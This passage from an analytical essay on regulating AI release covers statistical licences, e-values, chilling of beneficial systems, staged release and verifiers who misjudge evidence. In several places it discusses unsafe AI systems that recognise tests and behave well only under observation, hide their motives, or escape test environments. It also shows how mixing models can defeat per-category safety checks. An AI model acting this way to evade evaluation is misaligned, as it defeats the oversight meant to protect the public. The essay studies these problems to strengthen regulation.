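| Route to approval | Chance that a placebo passes | Expected profit if approval is worth $1 billion | If worth $10 billion | If worth $100 billion |
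|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.06% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45 million | 0 | $450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.9% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

The usual requirement of two successful trials deters companies from seeking approval for placebos, except when the drug would be among the most profitable. The loosest route doesn't deter them. It is looser than normal practice, but the FDA did approve the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after only one of its two trials had a statistically significant result. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, reputational damage and insurers who refuse to pay for doubtful drugs, all of which make a placebo less profitable.

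Clinical trial records suggest that drug companies drop weak candidates before the expensive stage. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results across phases* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020) analysed the main results that sponsors reported to a public American registry. Statistically significant results were more common in phase III, the last stage before approval, than in phase II. For large companies, almost all of the difference arose because they continued with drugs that had done well in phase II and abandoned others. The model predicts this kind of self-selection.

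For small companies, self-selection explained only part of the difference. The number of their phase III results also jumped at the 5% threshold for statistical significance, which could mean that some companies held back or adjusted results that fell just short. Across all the trials, however, the researchers found no cluster of results that barely passed. They could make these checks because drug companies register their trials publicly. AI developers have no comparable registry of early tests, so outsiders can't see which systems developers decided not to submit.

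### Letting the reward rise with the evidence

Under a fixed pass mark, a developer whose result only just passes gets the whole market. Bates and colleagues propose a *statistical contract* instead. Before paying for the test, the developer chooses a licence from a menu. Each licence sets the most that the developer may earn for each possible test result. The verifier puts a licence on the menu only if an applicant with an unsafe system would earn no more from it, on average, than the test costs.

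The table compares such a licence with a fixed pass mark for an AI test that costs $5 million. The probabilities are invented.

| Test result | Probability if the system is unsafe | Probability if it is safe | Earnings allowed by a fixed pass mark | Earnings allowed by a graded licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 90% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 9.5% | 30% | $500 million | $20 million |
| Excellent | 0.5% | 60% | $500 million | $500 million |

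The developer of an unsafe system expects to make $45 million under the fixed pass mark but to lose $0.6 million under the graded licence. The developer of a safe system still expects to make $301 million under the graded licence. In practice, the $20 million licence might allow release only to a few vetted customers, which would also limit the harm if the system turned out to be unsafe.

The mathematics behind these licences uses *e-values*. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define an e-value as a test score that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Here the hypothesis is that the system is unsafe. An e-value works like the payout from a $1 bet against that hypothesis, with the odds fixed before the test. If the system is unsafe, the bet returns $1 or less on average. A return of $100 is strong evidence of safety, because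 an unsafe system would produce a return that high at most 1% of the time.

Dividing the licence payments in the table by the $5 million cost gives e-values of 0, 4 and 100. For an unsafe system, they average 0.095 × 4 + 0.005 × 100 = 0.88. Bates and colleagues prove that a licence stops unsafe applicants from profiting if and only if its payment divided by the cost of the test is an e-value. They also prove that menus that meet this condition, and only those menus, give the best worst-case result to a verifier that knows nothing about the mix of applicants. In the worst case nearly every applicant is unsafe, so a verifier that lets unsafe applicants profit does harm.

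The verifier can let developers propose their own licences instead of writing the menu itself, and check only that each licence meets the condition. A developer maximising expected profit will usually propose an all-or-nothing licence whose false-pass rate is exactly *C*/*V*. The verifier needn't know what a release is worth, because a licence that lets the developer earn more must come with a stricter test. If the test costs $5 million, a release worth $500 million requires a false-pass rate of 1%, and one worth $5 billion requires 0.1%.

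Such low rates are hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a test's false-pass rate is below 1%, the verifier would have to try the test on about 300 systems deliberately made dangerous and see it catch them all. For a rate below 0.1%, the verifier would need about 3,000 such systems.

### Developers who are unsure, cautious or still experimenting

Bates and colleagues assume that an applicant knows whether its product works. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) assumes the applicant has only a private estimate, which is more realistic for AI and makes the verifier's task harder. With a false-pass rate of 1%, a developer that knows its system is unsafe would only break even by applying. But if safe systems always pass, a developer that thinks its system is 99.9% likely to be unsafe has a 1.1% chance of passing. That chance is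 worth $5.5 million, which is more than the cost of applying, so it applies.

Shi and colleagues calculate the highest share of approved products that could be bad, whatever the mix of applicants. If the test costs $5 million and a release is worth $500 million, nearly all approved systems could be unsafe at a false-pass rate of 1%, up to half at 0.5%, and up to about 10% at 0.1%. The verifier in the running example needs to be 90% sure that a system is safe, so it would have to set the false-pass rate at 0.1%, a tenth of the rate that deters developers who are certain their systems are unsafe.

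Shi and colleagues also study applicants who dislike risk, as most companies do to some extent. A cautious company won't gamble on a small chance of a large reward, so the verifier can deter it with a looser test. If the verifier underestimates this caution, it may set a test so strict that nobody applies. However, the simulated applicants start with only twice the cost of the test. A $5 million test is a minor expense for a large AI developer, so caution would probably do little to keep it from applying, though it could matter much more for a start-up.

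*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models applicants who choose how much evidence to collect. In the model, a company whose product is worse than existing products runs the smallest trial the rules allow, because more data would cost more and reduce its chance of passing. An AI developer that knew its system was unsafe would similarly prefer the shortest permitted test, so the verifier should set a minimum length.

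Hossain and colleagues show that applicants with bad products stop applying once the test reaches a critical threshold. A stricter test keeps out no more bad products and loses some good ones. Using rough public figures on costs and revenues, they find that the FDA's usual 5% threshold is close to the critical one for drugs with typical revenues. For a cancer drug that earns about $5 billion, the critical threshold is between 10% and 20%, so the FDA could relax its test without attracting bad applicants.

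This reassuring result depends on counting the cost of both developing and testing the drug. An AI developer usually finds out how dangerous a system is only after training it, when the training money is already spent. Suppose training cost $200 million, testing costs $5 million and a release is worth $500 million. A verifier that counted both costs would accept a false-pass rate of up to 41%. But a developer that has just found its system to be dangerous compares the $500 million only with the $5 million it has yet to spend, so only a rate below 1% would deter it.

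AI developers also tend to test in stages and look at the results as they go. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) allow an applicant to change its approach after each result and stop whenever it likes. Under an ordinary pass mark, the applicant could keep testing until it got a lucky run, then stop. The solution is an *e-process*, a running score that averages at most 1 for a bad product no matter when the applicant stops. Chugg and colleagues prove that when the verifier pays the reward only at the end, the rule prevents bad products from being profitable on average under any stopping strategy if and only if the reward divided by the entry cost is an e-process.

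The verifier can also offer rewards that the applicant receives along the way and keeps even if later results are worse. A bad product has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching a score of 10, and at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. The verifier can promise a payment at each milestone, as long as the payments, each divided by its milestone score, add up to no more than the entry cost.

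| Score the evidence must reach | Extra earnings allowed | Most that a bad applicant can expect from it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10 million | $1 million |
| 100 | $200 million | $2 million |
| 1,000 | $2 billion | $2 million |

In this hypothetical example, a developer that pays $5 million to apply can expect at most $5 million back if its system is unsafe. This guarantee fails if the developer can run tests in secret and submit only the good results. An AI verifier could use milestones to widen access to a system gradually as evidence accumulates.

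### Rules that a random mixture can defeat

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* applies licences of this kind directly to AI. It studies when a menu of licences can have two properties, given a verifier that can see what an AI service does but can't look inside it. A menu has *obedience* if no developer that breaks the rule expects to recover its entry fee from any licence. It has *feasibility* if every developer that complies can find a licence that pays more than the fee on average. When a menu has both properties, developers that break the rule choose not to apply, and those that comply do.

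Some rules make this impossible. Every system has an *evidence distribution*, the pattern of results it would produce if the verifier could test it forever. The paper proves that a menu with both properties exists if and only if the evidence distributions that break the rule form a closed, convex set, which statisticians call a *credal set*. *Convex* means that any random mixture of non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant. *Closed* means that the set includes its boundary, so a system exactly on the limit counts as breaking the rule.

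The condition is necessary because the average earnings from a mixture of systems are the weighted average of what each system would earn. If a licence would pay $4 million on average for one system and $5 million for another, it would pay $4.5 million on average for a service that used each half the time. A menu that deters two developers therefore also deters any developer whose results look like a mixture of theirs. If the rule treats that mixture as compliant, the menu isn't feasible.

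The condition is also sufficient, because a flat boundary can separate a closed, convex non-compliant set from any compliant system. The paper converts each boundary into a licence that pays more than the fee for the compliant system and no more than the fee for any non-compliant one.

A reasonable rule can fail. Suppose an AI service must answer more than 70% of questions correctly in each of two languages. Model A scores 95% in the first language and 55% in the second, and model B scores 55% and 95%. Both fail. But a developer that owns both models can send each question to one of them at random. The service then scores 75% in each language and passes, although neither model has improved.

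A single model that scored 75% in both languages would produce the same evidence, so no licence could reward it without also rewarding the mixture. The paper suggests two ways out, and both have a cost here:

- The verifier could treat every mixture of failing models as a failure. A model that scores 100% and 70% fails, and so does one that scores 70% and 100%, but an equal mixture of the two scores 85% in each language. The verifier would therefore have to require an average above 85%, which would exclude a model that scored 80% in both languages and met the original rule.
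- The verifier could set a minimum for the average score instead of for each language. Mixing can't defeat this rule, but a minimum of 70% would admit both A and B, which average 75%.

Checklists of requirements cause the same problem. The set of models that fail a single requirement may be convex. If two models both fail in the first language, for example, any mixture of them fails there too. But a developer fails the checklist if its model fails any item, so the non-compliant set is the union of the sets for each item, and a union of convex sets usually isn't convex. Models that fail different items can then pass all of them when mixed. Wasil and colleagues propose a checklist of this kind, with a separate risk threshold for each category of harm.

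The mixture gives users in both languages 75% correct answers, but approving a mixture can be harmful when requests are dangerous. Suppose a system may answer at most 1% of requests for help with biological weapons and at most 1% of requests for help with cyberattacks. Model A never answers the biological requests but answers 1.5% of the cyberattack requests, and model B does the reverse. Each fails alone, but an equal mixture answers 0.75% of each kind and passes. Someone who asks the mixture 200 times for help with either kind of attack has a 78% chance of getting it, assuming independent tries, whereas each model alone would always refuse one kind.

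A verifier with inside access could prevent some of this by testing each model separately. The theorem covers only verifiers that judge a service by its outputs. But a single model can also vary its behaviour at random, so separate tests wouldn't prevent all of it.

In the first of the paper's three small experiments, a simulated developer chose at random among three forbidden patterns of results. A verifier that compared the evidence with each forbidden pattern separately gave this developer a licence, but a verifier that also compared it with every mixture of the patterns did not.

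The second experiment used photographs in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. A model can score well by using the background instead of the bird, and the rule forbade this. The entry fee was 15 and the most a licence could pay was 250. After an initial 300 samples, the licence of a model trained to avoid the shortcut grew to the full 250, while an ordinary model's licence never recovered the fee. The difference came mainly from the hard pictures, such as water birds on land. However, the verifier had used an ordinary model to define a violation, and an AI safety verifier would rarely have such a good example of the danger it was looking for.

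The third experiment simulated a fairness rule that required the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions to be less than 0.6. The verifier's measure overstated the gap, giving 0.58 when the true gap was 0.5. Developers with a true gap of 0.5 stayed out although they complied, while those with a gap of 0.45 took part. The measure still kept out developers that broke the rule, but it also deterred some that only just met it.

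### Where AI differs from a drug trial

Graded licences require somebody to limit what a developer earns. The FDA doesn't cap drug companies' prices or profits, and the recent proposals in Washington and London would regulate whether a developer may release a system, not how much the developer may earn from it. Limiting the number of customers could serve as a substitute, but a developer could still profit from an unsafe system by using it internally or by attracting investment. If the developer publishes the weights, the verifier can't limit the system's use at all.

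The verifier must also know what the test costs the developer. If the verifier thinks a test costs $5 million but the developer can run it for $1 million, a licence that pays an unsafe applicant $5 million on average leaves that applicant with a $4 million profit. Charging an entry fee would largely solve this problem, because the verifier knows its own fee. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* includes such a fee in its model.

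A bigger difference is that each patient in a drug trial adds roughly independent evidence, so more patients make the evidence stronger. Suppose the verifier believes that unsafe AI systems misbehave in at least 5% of test tasks. Each task without misbehaviour then multiplies the e-value by 1/0.95, and after 90 such tasks it passes 100, enough for a $500 million release. But if half of all unsafe systems recognise the test and behave well throughout, more than 50% of unsafe systems will reach that score. A developer submitting an unsafe system would then expect a profit of about $247 million. The guarantee holds only if the verifier's description of unsafe systems includes those that behave well during tests.

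Rare harms create a similar difficulty. If a system counts as unsafe when it fails at least once in 100,000 uses, a $500 million release with a $5 million test would require about 460,000 trials without a failure, and a $5 billion release would require about 690,000. A developer could run that many automated prompts, but it couldn't stage that many attempts to build a biological weapon. It would have to use proxy tasks, and the e-value would measure the evidence about those tasks, not about the catastrophe.

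Deterrence depends on what the developer believes. It works best against a company that has found a danger and is tempted to apply anyway in the hope of passing the test. A company that wrongly believes its system is safe will expect to pass and will apply under any of these contracts, so only the test can stop it. For systems that might hide their motives, such mistakes may be more common than deliberate gambles.

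## Would beneficial systems be held back?

A rule that deters developers of unsafe systems from applying will also deter some developers of safe ones, a kind of loss economists call *chilling*. A translation tool for a language with few speakers might never reach its users because the tests cost more than the tool would earn. A much more capable system might stay in the laboratory, even though it is safe, because nobody knows how to prove that it is.

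### Why a burden of proof should count what it discourages

In older economic models of the burden of proof, people decide whether to do something harmful, and the best burden is the one that deters the most harm. Kaplow (2011), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, adds people who want to do something beneficial but may give up because a court could mistake it for something harmful. The best burden then has to balance deterring harmful acts against chilling beneficial ones. His short companion paper, *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, mentions product launches as one setting outside the courts where the same question comes up.

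Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) gives the fullest version of the argument. It treats mistaken findings of liability as the legal system's major drawback apart from the expense of running it. Doctors who fear being wrongly held liable may turn away high-risk patients, and companies with the same fear may compete less aggressively.

Most of Kaplow's article is about penalties for past acts, but one part covers permission for future ones, such as licences for nuclear plants and approval of large mergers. AI isn't among the examples, but a rule about releasing AI systems would work in much the same way. Before demanding slightly stronger proof of safety, the verifier would compare the net harm that the additional blocked unsafe systems would have done with the good that the additional blocked safe systems would have done. In the running example, where an unsafe release loses 9 and a safe one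 gains 1, stronger proof is worth demanding if it blocks fewer than nine additional safe systems for each additional unsafe one.

No single standard therefore suits every system. Kaplow gives the example of a driving test, where the examiner should be much surer about someone who will carry hazardous substances than about an ordinary driver.

He also separates people who give up from people whom the authority turns down. Those who give up have the least to gain, while those wrongly turned down are a roughly random selection, so they include some with a lot to gain. For AI, this makes losing systems to cost seem less harmful than losing them to the authority's errors, but only if a developer's profit is a fair guide to what a system is worth to everyone else. A free tool that recognises crop diseases might earn its developer nothing and still be very valuable to farmers.

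### When testing costs too much

Suppose a developer knows its system is safe, but the test is unreliable and will pass it with probability 0.6. Testing costs 30, and a release is worth 40 to the developer. On average the test would bring in 0.6 × 40 = 24, which is less than it costs, so the developer doesn't apply. If society as a whole would gain 100 from the release, it loses an average of 0.6 × 100 − 30 = 30 when the developer doesn't apply.

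Kaplow mentions this effect of application costs in a footnote. In this example, the developer would apply only if a release were worth more than 50.

A better test would solve the problem. If it passed 80% of safe systems, applying would bring in 32 and the developer would go ahead. A government could also give developers a grant of just over 6 towards testing, or pay just over 10 to any developer whose system passes. Either would be enough, and both would cost the public about 6 on average for a safe system. The payment for passing is better because it gives less to developers of unsafe systems. A developer whose unsafe system had a 5% chance of passing would expect only about 0.5 from the payment, but would get the full 6 from the grant.

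Testing costs alone would rarely stop a large company from releasing a system, because they are small compared with what the release is worth to it. The systems at risk of being held back are those from universities, small firms and charities, and those that mostly benefit people who don't pay for them. Many of these systems would be too weak to cause a catastrophe, so a verifier could exempt them from the most expensive tests at little risk.

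### When the answer comes too late

Even a system that passes loses value during the review. If a safe system stays useful for two years before a better one replaces it, a six-month review removes a quarter of its value. The developer with an 80% chance of passing would then expect 0.8 × 30 = 24 from a test that costs 30, and would give up after all.

Delay can also reduce safety. Blaise Metreweli, head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, told a conference in Doha on 5 December 2026 that defenders were racing to patch vulnerabilities that AI had discovered, as Constantin (2026) reports in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*. If a system that finds and repairs such flaws spent six months under review, attackers could exploit the flaws during that time. Metreweli still wants independent testing before release. But the speed of a review depends on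 the people doing it, and she compared the £80 million a year that Britain's AI Security Institute receives with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion.

### When safe systems fail the test

If tests were perfect and free, a stricter standard would improve the result for society. Real tests fail some safe systems and pass some unsafe ones. Suppose that 60 of 100 systems are safe, and that the best available test passes 90% of safe systems and 5% of unsafe ones. Then 54 of the 60 safe systems pass, along with 2 of the 40 unsafe ones, so a system that passes is about 96% likely to be safe (54/56).

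If the verifier's standard is 90%, it releases all 56 systems that pass, and the average result is 0.54 − 0.02 × 9 = 0.36. If its standard is 98%, it releases nothing and the result is 0, because only about 96% of the systems that pass are safe. The stricter standard would have made developers choose a better test if one existed. Since none does here, its only effect is to block 54 safe systems in order to stop 2 unsafe ones.

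The verifier could run the test twice. The table assumes that the two results are independent, and the last column sets the loss from an unsafe release at 1 instead of 9.

| Rule | Safe systems released (of 60) | Unsafe systems released (of 40) | Chance that a released system is safe | Average result | Average result if an unsafe release loses only 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass one test | 54 | 2 | 96.4% | 0.36 | 0.52 |
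| Pass either of two | 59.4 | 3.9 | 93.8% | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Pass both | 48.6 | 0.1 | 99.8% | 0.48 | 0.49 |

Requiring two passes meets the 98% standard and gives the best result when an unsafe release is very harmful, although it blocks almost twice as many safe systems. When the harm is small, the ranking reverses, and the verifier should give failed systems a second chance. These figures illustrate Kaplow's point about the driving test. A regulator that used the same rule for a customer-service chatbot and a system that could help design a virus would be using the wrong rule for at least one of them.

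If the 2 unsafe systems passed because they recognised the test, a second run wouldn't catch them. It would also block some safe systems by accident, so the average result would fall from its one-test level to about 0.31.

### When nobody can show that a safe system is safe

Sometimes no practical test could provide the required confidence. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. If each trial needed an hour of an expert's time, that would be about 150 years of full-time work.

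A system that meets the threshold could easily fail the test. One that fails once in 200,000 uses is twice as safe as the rule requires, but has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 trials without a failure. A system ten times as safe as required has a 74% chance. To be fairly sure of passing, a developer must make its system far safer than the stated limit or pay for many more trials so that the verifier can tolerate a few failures. Legislators may not realise that the risk threshold they choose is in effect much stricter than its stated value.

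More trials also wouldn't distinguish a safe system from one that hides its motives and behaves well under observation.

### What happened in medicine

Drug regulation has the longest record of a rule like this. Starting in 1938, American companies had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but their application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected in time. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, Congress required companies to prove that a drug also worked and barred them from selling it until the FDA approved it.

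In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the law's cost. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. Using a statistical model based on the earlier period, he estimated that the number would have stayed near its old level without the law. He also found little sign that the law had mainly removed useless drugs, and he compared its net effect to a 5% to 10% tax on prescription medicines.

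Critics doubted that he could tell useless drugs from useful ones by their sales, since doctors may keep prescribing a drug that doesn't work. They also noted that introductions had begun to fall before 1962, perhaps because companies had already made the easier discoveries. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tried to separate the causes by comparing the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof that a drug worked. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell roughly sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British fall reflects all the causes the two countries shared, the American law roughly halved the productivity of research, which is a large effect but much less than the whole decline. The comparison is imperfect because Britain had introduced its own safety reviews after thalidomide.

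Medical devices provide a more recent test. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and those in the highest class usually need clinical evidence before sale. A 2010 survey of American device companies by Josh Makower and colleagues put average spending on the stages linked to FDA approval at about $75 million for a device in the highest class and $24 million for one that qualified for a lighter review. The companies reported these figures themselves and had an interest in making regulation look expensive. The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device to a lower class. In *Regulating the Innovators*, the economist Parker Rogers compared types it had moved with similar types it hadn't. Innovation increased after the moves, especially among small and inexperienced firms, and rates of serious injury and death did not rise measurably. For some devices, reports of harm fell. Rogers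 suggests that companies took more care because lighter approval left them more exposed to lawsuits.

This evidence supports relaxing a rule once a type of product is well understood, but it is much weaker support for starting without one. The FDA chose which devices to move, presumably those it had come to regard as less dangerous. Lawsuits also work better when a faulty device injures one identifiable patient at a time than when a catastrophe causes damages that would bankrupt the company responsible.

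Approval can also increase the use of good products. Daniel Carpenter, Justin Grimmer and Eric Lomazoff modelled this effect in *Approval Regulation and Endogenous Consumer Confidence* (2010). If buyers can't judge quality themselves, a demanding regulator gives them a reason to try products they would otherwise avoid. Suppose a hospital gains 100 from a safe AI system and loses 200 from an unsafe one. If 60% of systems are safe, the hospital expects to lose 20 by adopting one, so it adopts none. Once a system has passed the test in the example above, the hospital expects to gain about 89 by adopting it. Although 6 safe systems fail the test, the 54 that pass gain a customer they would not have had without it.

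The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee makes a similar argument when it says that AI won't spread through the British economy unless people trust it. This argument alone doesn't show that a law is needed, because a developer that wanted the hospital's business could voluntarily hire a respected assessor. The argument is also weakest for the most serious risks. Most victims of an engineered virus would never have been customers of the system that helped design it, so customers' trust wouldn't reflect the danger to those victims.

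### Would the rule be a ban?

A law that requires developers to prove their systems safe can still leave room for doubt, for example by setting the standard at 90% or even 98%. A developer can meet that standard for a system that plainly lacks dangerous abilities. Some critics argue that the law would simply forbid the most capable systems, because nobody knows what proof of safety would look like for them. They are right about systems that have dangerous abilities and might conceal their motives, which would be banned until researchers learned how to show that they were safe.

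Supporters can accept this and reply that waiting is the correct decision when a mistake is permanent. In the running example, releasing every system that passes today's imperfect test yields 0.36. If a perfect test will be available in a year, waiting for it yields 0.6 minus whatever the delay destroys, so waiting is better if the delay destroys less than 40% of that value. If the developer could withdraw an unsafe system quickly, reducing its harm from 9 to 1, releasing today would yield 0.52, and waiting would be better only if the delay destroyed less than about 13%.

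Much depends on whether a release can be undone. Metreweli said that "Released models cannot be recalled". This is literally true of *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download and keep, and she wants her proposals to cover them. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, but it can't take back a weapon design that somebody has already copied. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak safeguards for irreversible release as a separate gap in British rules, which makes sense if developers should have to provide more proof when a release is harder to reverse.

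Waiting is useful only if better evidence arrives. A developer that can't release a $500 million system without a new kind of test has a strong reason to invent one, much stronger than if it could release the system anyway. But once it publishes the method, its competitors can use it too, so each company would prefer that another develop the test. Without public money for the missing research, a temporary ban could last a long time.

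### Where the work would go instead

Kaplow's analysis of permission assumes that forbidden acts don't happen. He thinks this is realistic in some industries, since a utility could hardly run an unlicensed nuclear plant in secret. The assumption is less realistic for AI, where a developer that can't release a system may use it privately, sell it abroad or lose its customers to a competitor the rule doesn't cover.

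If the law covers only release, a developer can still use a blocked system for its own research and software, and blocking release makes that use relatively more attractive. Some of the worst dangers can arise without a release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that AI agents have already broken out of test environments and accessed government systems, and it includes weak controls on internal deployment, training and containment among the ten gaps it identifies. Requiring proof of safety before any internal use would make that proof hard to obtain, because developers must run a system to gather evidence about it. A more workable rule would require proof of containment before a developer uses the system internally, and proof of safety before it lets others use it.

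In a BBC interview on 6 December 2026, the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He argued that if Britain acted alone, it could lose access to technology developed overseas, including technology it needs to deal with AI's risks, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the government had made a related argument in September against an emergency power to switch off dangerous models, saying that blocking them in Britain would achieve little if they remained available elsewhere.

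The loss of access that Reynolds fears is a case of chilling by cost in which a whole country goes without a system. Suppose a test costs $30 million and a release is worth $500 million worldwide, of which Britain accounts for 5%, or $25 million. A developer wouldn't run the test for Britain alone, even if the system were certain to pass. If the United States required the same test, or if several countries agreed to accept one set of results, the additional cost of entering Britain would be close to zero and the objection would be much weaker. The government intends to seek international agreement on AI safety during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. Until then, Reynolds's objection is strongest against tests that only Britain requires, and weakest against a rule that developers must share results they already have. However, Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*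 that Reynolds applied the objection to compulsory independent testing in general.

The rule's reach also depends on whether it applies to training or release. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, an image-generator developer, partly for using its pictures in training. By the time of the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain and dropped that claim (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). A burden of proof on training could fail in the same way, because a company can train its system in another country. A burden of proof on release can reach a foreign developer that sells in Britain, although it can't stop a foreign criminal from using an open-weight model to attack British hospitals.

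If a rule binds only some developers, blocking their systems may send users to worse ones from developers it doesn't bind. The calculations so far count blocking as 0, which assumes that nothing replaces the blocked system. Suppose instead that half of its use moves to untested systems that average −3. Blocking then counts as −1.5, and the verifier should release any system that is more than 75% likely to be safe, instead of 90%. If a tenth of the use moved, the threshold would be 87%.

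A developer could use this reasoning to argue for almost any release, and it has an obvious interest in exaggerating how many users would leave. Those users may also switch to untested systems even if the verifier approves the release, in which case blocking it isn't responsible for the harm. If a government can regulate the rivals, applying the rule to them is better than lowering the standard for everyone. The argument is most convincing for systems that already have a close, freely downloadable substitute, because withholding an ability that anyone can already get protects very little.

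### Staged release

A verifier has options between full release and none. Under *staged release*, a developer first offers the system to a small group, such as vetted companies, and widens access as evidence accumulates. Drug trials similarly move from a few volunteers to thousands of patients.

Of the 56 systems that pass the imperfect test, 2 are unsafe. Suppose the verifier first allows each system 5% of its eventual use, and this exposes nine in ten of the unsafe ones before access widens. If benefits and harms both grow in proportion to use, the first stage yields a net benefit of 0.05 × 0.36 = 0.018. The second stage includes the 54 safe systems and, on average, 0.2 unsafe ones, and yields 0.95 × (0.54 − 0.002 × 9) ≈ 0.496. The total is about 0.51, compared with 0.36 for immediate full release. A system that passes the first stage is 99.6% likely to be safe, so the verifier could require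 a 98% probability of safety for wide release without blocking every system, provided it accepted 96% for the limited first stage.

Limited use also provides evidence that laboratory tests can't. A thousand users who each make ten requests a day would produce 300,000 requests in a month, as many trials as the 1 in 100,000 threshold requires. Because the requests are real, they are more likely to expose a system that behaves well only when it recognises a test. The developer earns revenue in the meantime, which helps small firms that couldn't afford to wait for full approval.

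Staging works badly when the first few users could cause most of the harm. If one of them could obtain a complete weapon design, or if the system could escape its developer's control on the first day, the whole loss would occur in the first stage. The average result would then be 0.36 again, minus the loss from the delay. Requests from vetted companies are also a poor sample of what criminals would ask for. For these dangers, the verifier needs convincing evidence before anyone outside the laboratory has access. Publishing the weights should be the last stage, because the developer cannot restrict access afterwards, whatever it learns.

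The verifier must also learn of failures and be able to act on them. A developer hoping for wider access has an incentive to overlook an incident or describe it as minor, and customers who depend on a system will resist losing it. Britain currently has neither mandatory incident reporting nor a power to halt deployment, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government to close these two gaps as well. Without these measures, a developer could widen access on schedule regardless of what happened in the first stage.

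## What changes if the verifier cannot interpret the evidence?

Like Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, most of the predictions so far assume that the verifier knows how informative each test is. An AI verifier might misjudge how good a test is, accept the developer's explanation of the results, or receive more material than it can read.

### Misjudging a test

Suppose a verifier needs 90% confidence and expects the test that one in six unsafe systems pass. The developer instead uses an easier test that half of them pass, and the verifier doesn't notice. In the running example, the verifier then releases the 60% of systems that are safe and half of the 40% that are unsafe. A system that passes is only 75% likely to be safe, and the average result is 0.6 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.2, rather than the 0 the verifier expected.

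That is worse than blocking everything (0) but better than releasing everything (−3). Even a badly misread test keeps some unsafe systems off the market. But if the verifier believed any false-pass rate the developer claimed, the developer would use a test that every system passes, and the result would be −3.

A verifier that knows it can't judge tests might distrust all of them and block every system. No safe system is then released, and developers have no reason to pay for a better test because it wouldn't change the decision. Suppose some developers use a test that only 3% of unsafe systems pass, others use one that half of unsafe systems pass, and the verifier can't tell which is which. It can rely on a pass only if at least 71% of developers use the better test. But any developer can raise its chance of release from 61% to 80% by switching to the easier test, so the share using the better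 test will fall below 71% and the verifier will block everything again.

The verifier can deter the developer from using a weak test without catching every one. The developer's chance of release is 2/3 with the one-in-six test and 0.8 with the easier test if the verifier misses the weakness. If the verifier spots and rejects the easier test with probability *d*, the chance of release with that test falls to 0.8 × (1 − *d*), and the developer does better with the stronger test when *d* is above one in six. A verifier that would spot the weak test 15% of the time gets an average result of −1.02. One that would spot it 20% of the time gets 0, because the developer uses the stronger test instead.

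The threshold is this low because of favourable assumptions. The developer doesn't know whether its system is safe, cares only about release, and can choose only between these two tests, which cost the same. The verifier never rejects the stronger test by mistake, and a developer caught using the weaker one gets no second chance. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the assumptions | How often the verifier must spot the weak test |
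|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| The stronger test costs $20 million more, and a release is worth $500 million | 22% |
| The verifier wrongly rejects 10% of stronger tests | 25% |
| The developer knows its system is unsafe | 67% |
| A rejected developer can try again with the stronger test at no cost | No rate is high enough |

A modestly skilled verifier can therefore influence an honest but opportunistic developer, but not one that knows its system is dangerous. Free second attempts eliminate this effect, so the verifier should discourage retries, for instance by charging a new fee or imposing a long wait after a rejection.

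A verifier that can't judge a test's design may still be able to count how many systems pass. If 60% of systems are safe, about 67% should pass the stronger test, while 80% would pass the easier one. This difference would usually be noticeable over a hundred submissions. It would be much harder to see among the most capable systems, because developers release few of them.

A verifier can also misjudge evidence by treating an incomplete file as complete. Demougin and Fluet assume that courts understand why each party shows some evidence and withholds the rest. In their example, a well-informed defendant's silence counts against him. If the court makes this inference from silence, files like his make a careless defendant 10.4 percentage points more likely to lose than a careful one. If the court takes the files at face value, the gap is 8.4 points, so about a fifth of the deterrent effect disappears.

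A rule can make up for a verifier's inability to interpret silence. If the law tells a court to rule against a defendant who stays silent, the court doesn't have to work out what his silence means. Blocking release by default likewise spares an AI verifier from having to interpret a developer's silence. People do seem to need such a rule. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes an experiment without immediate feedback in which senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, because receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence. But the default helps only when a developer submits nothing, since somebody still has to interpret any file it submits, however selective.

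### Accepting the developer's explanation

A verifier can have complete and accurate results and still not know what they mean. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) study people who persuade others by interpreting data that everyone can already see. The listener can't come up with interpretations herself, but she accepts the one that makes the data most likely, given what she believed beforehand.

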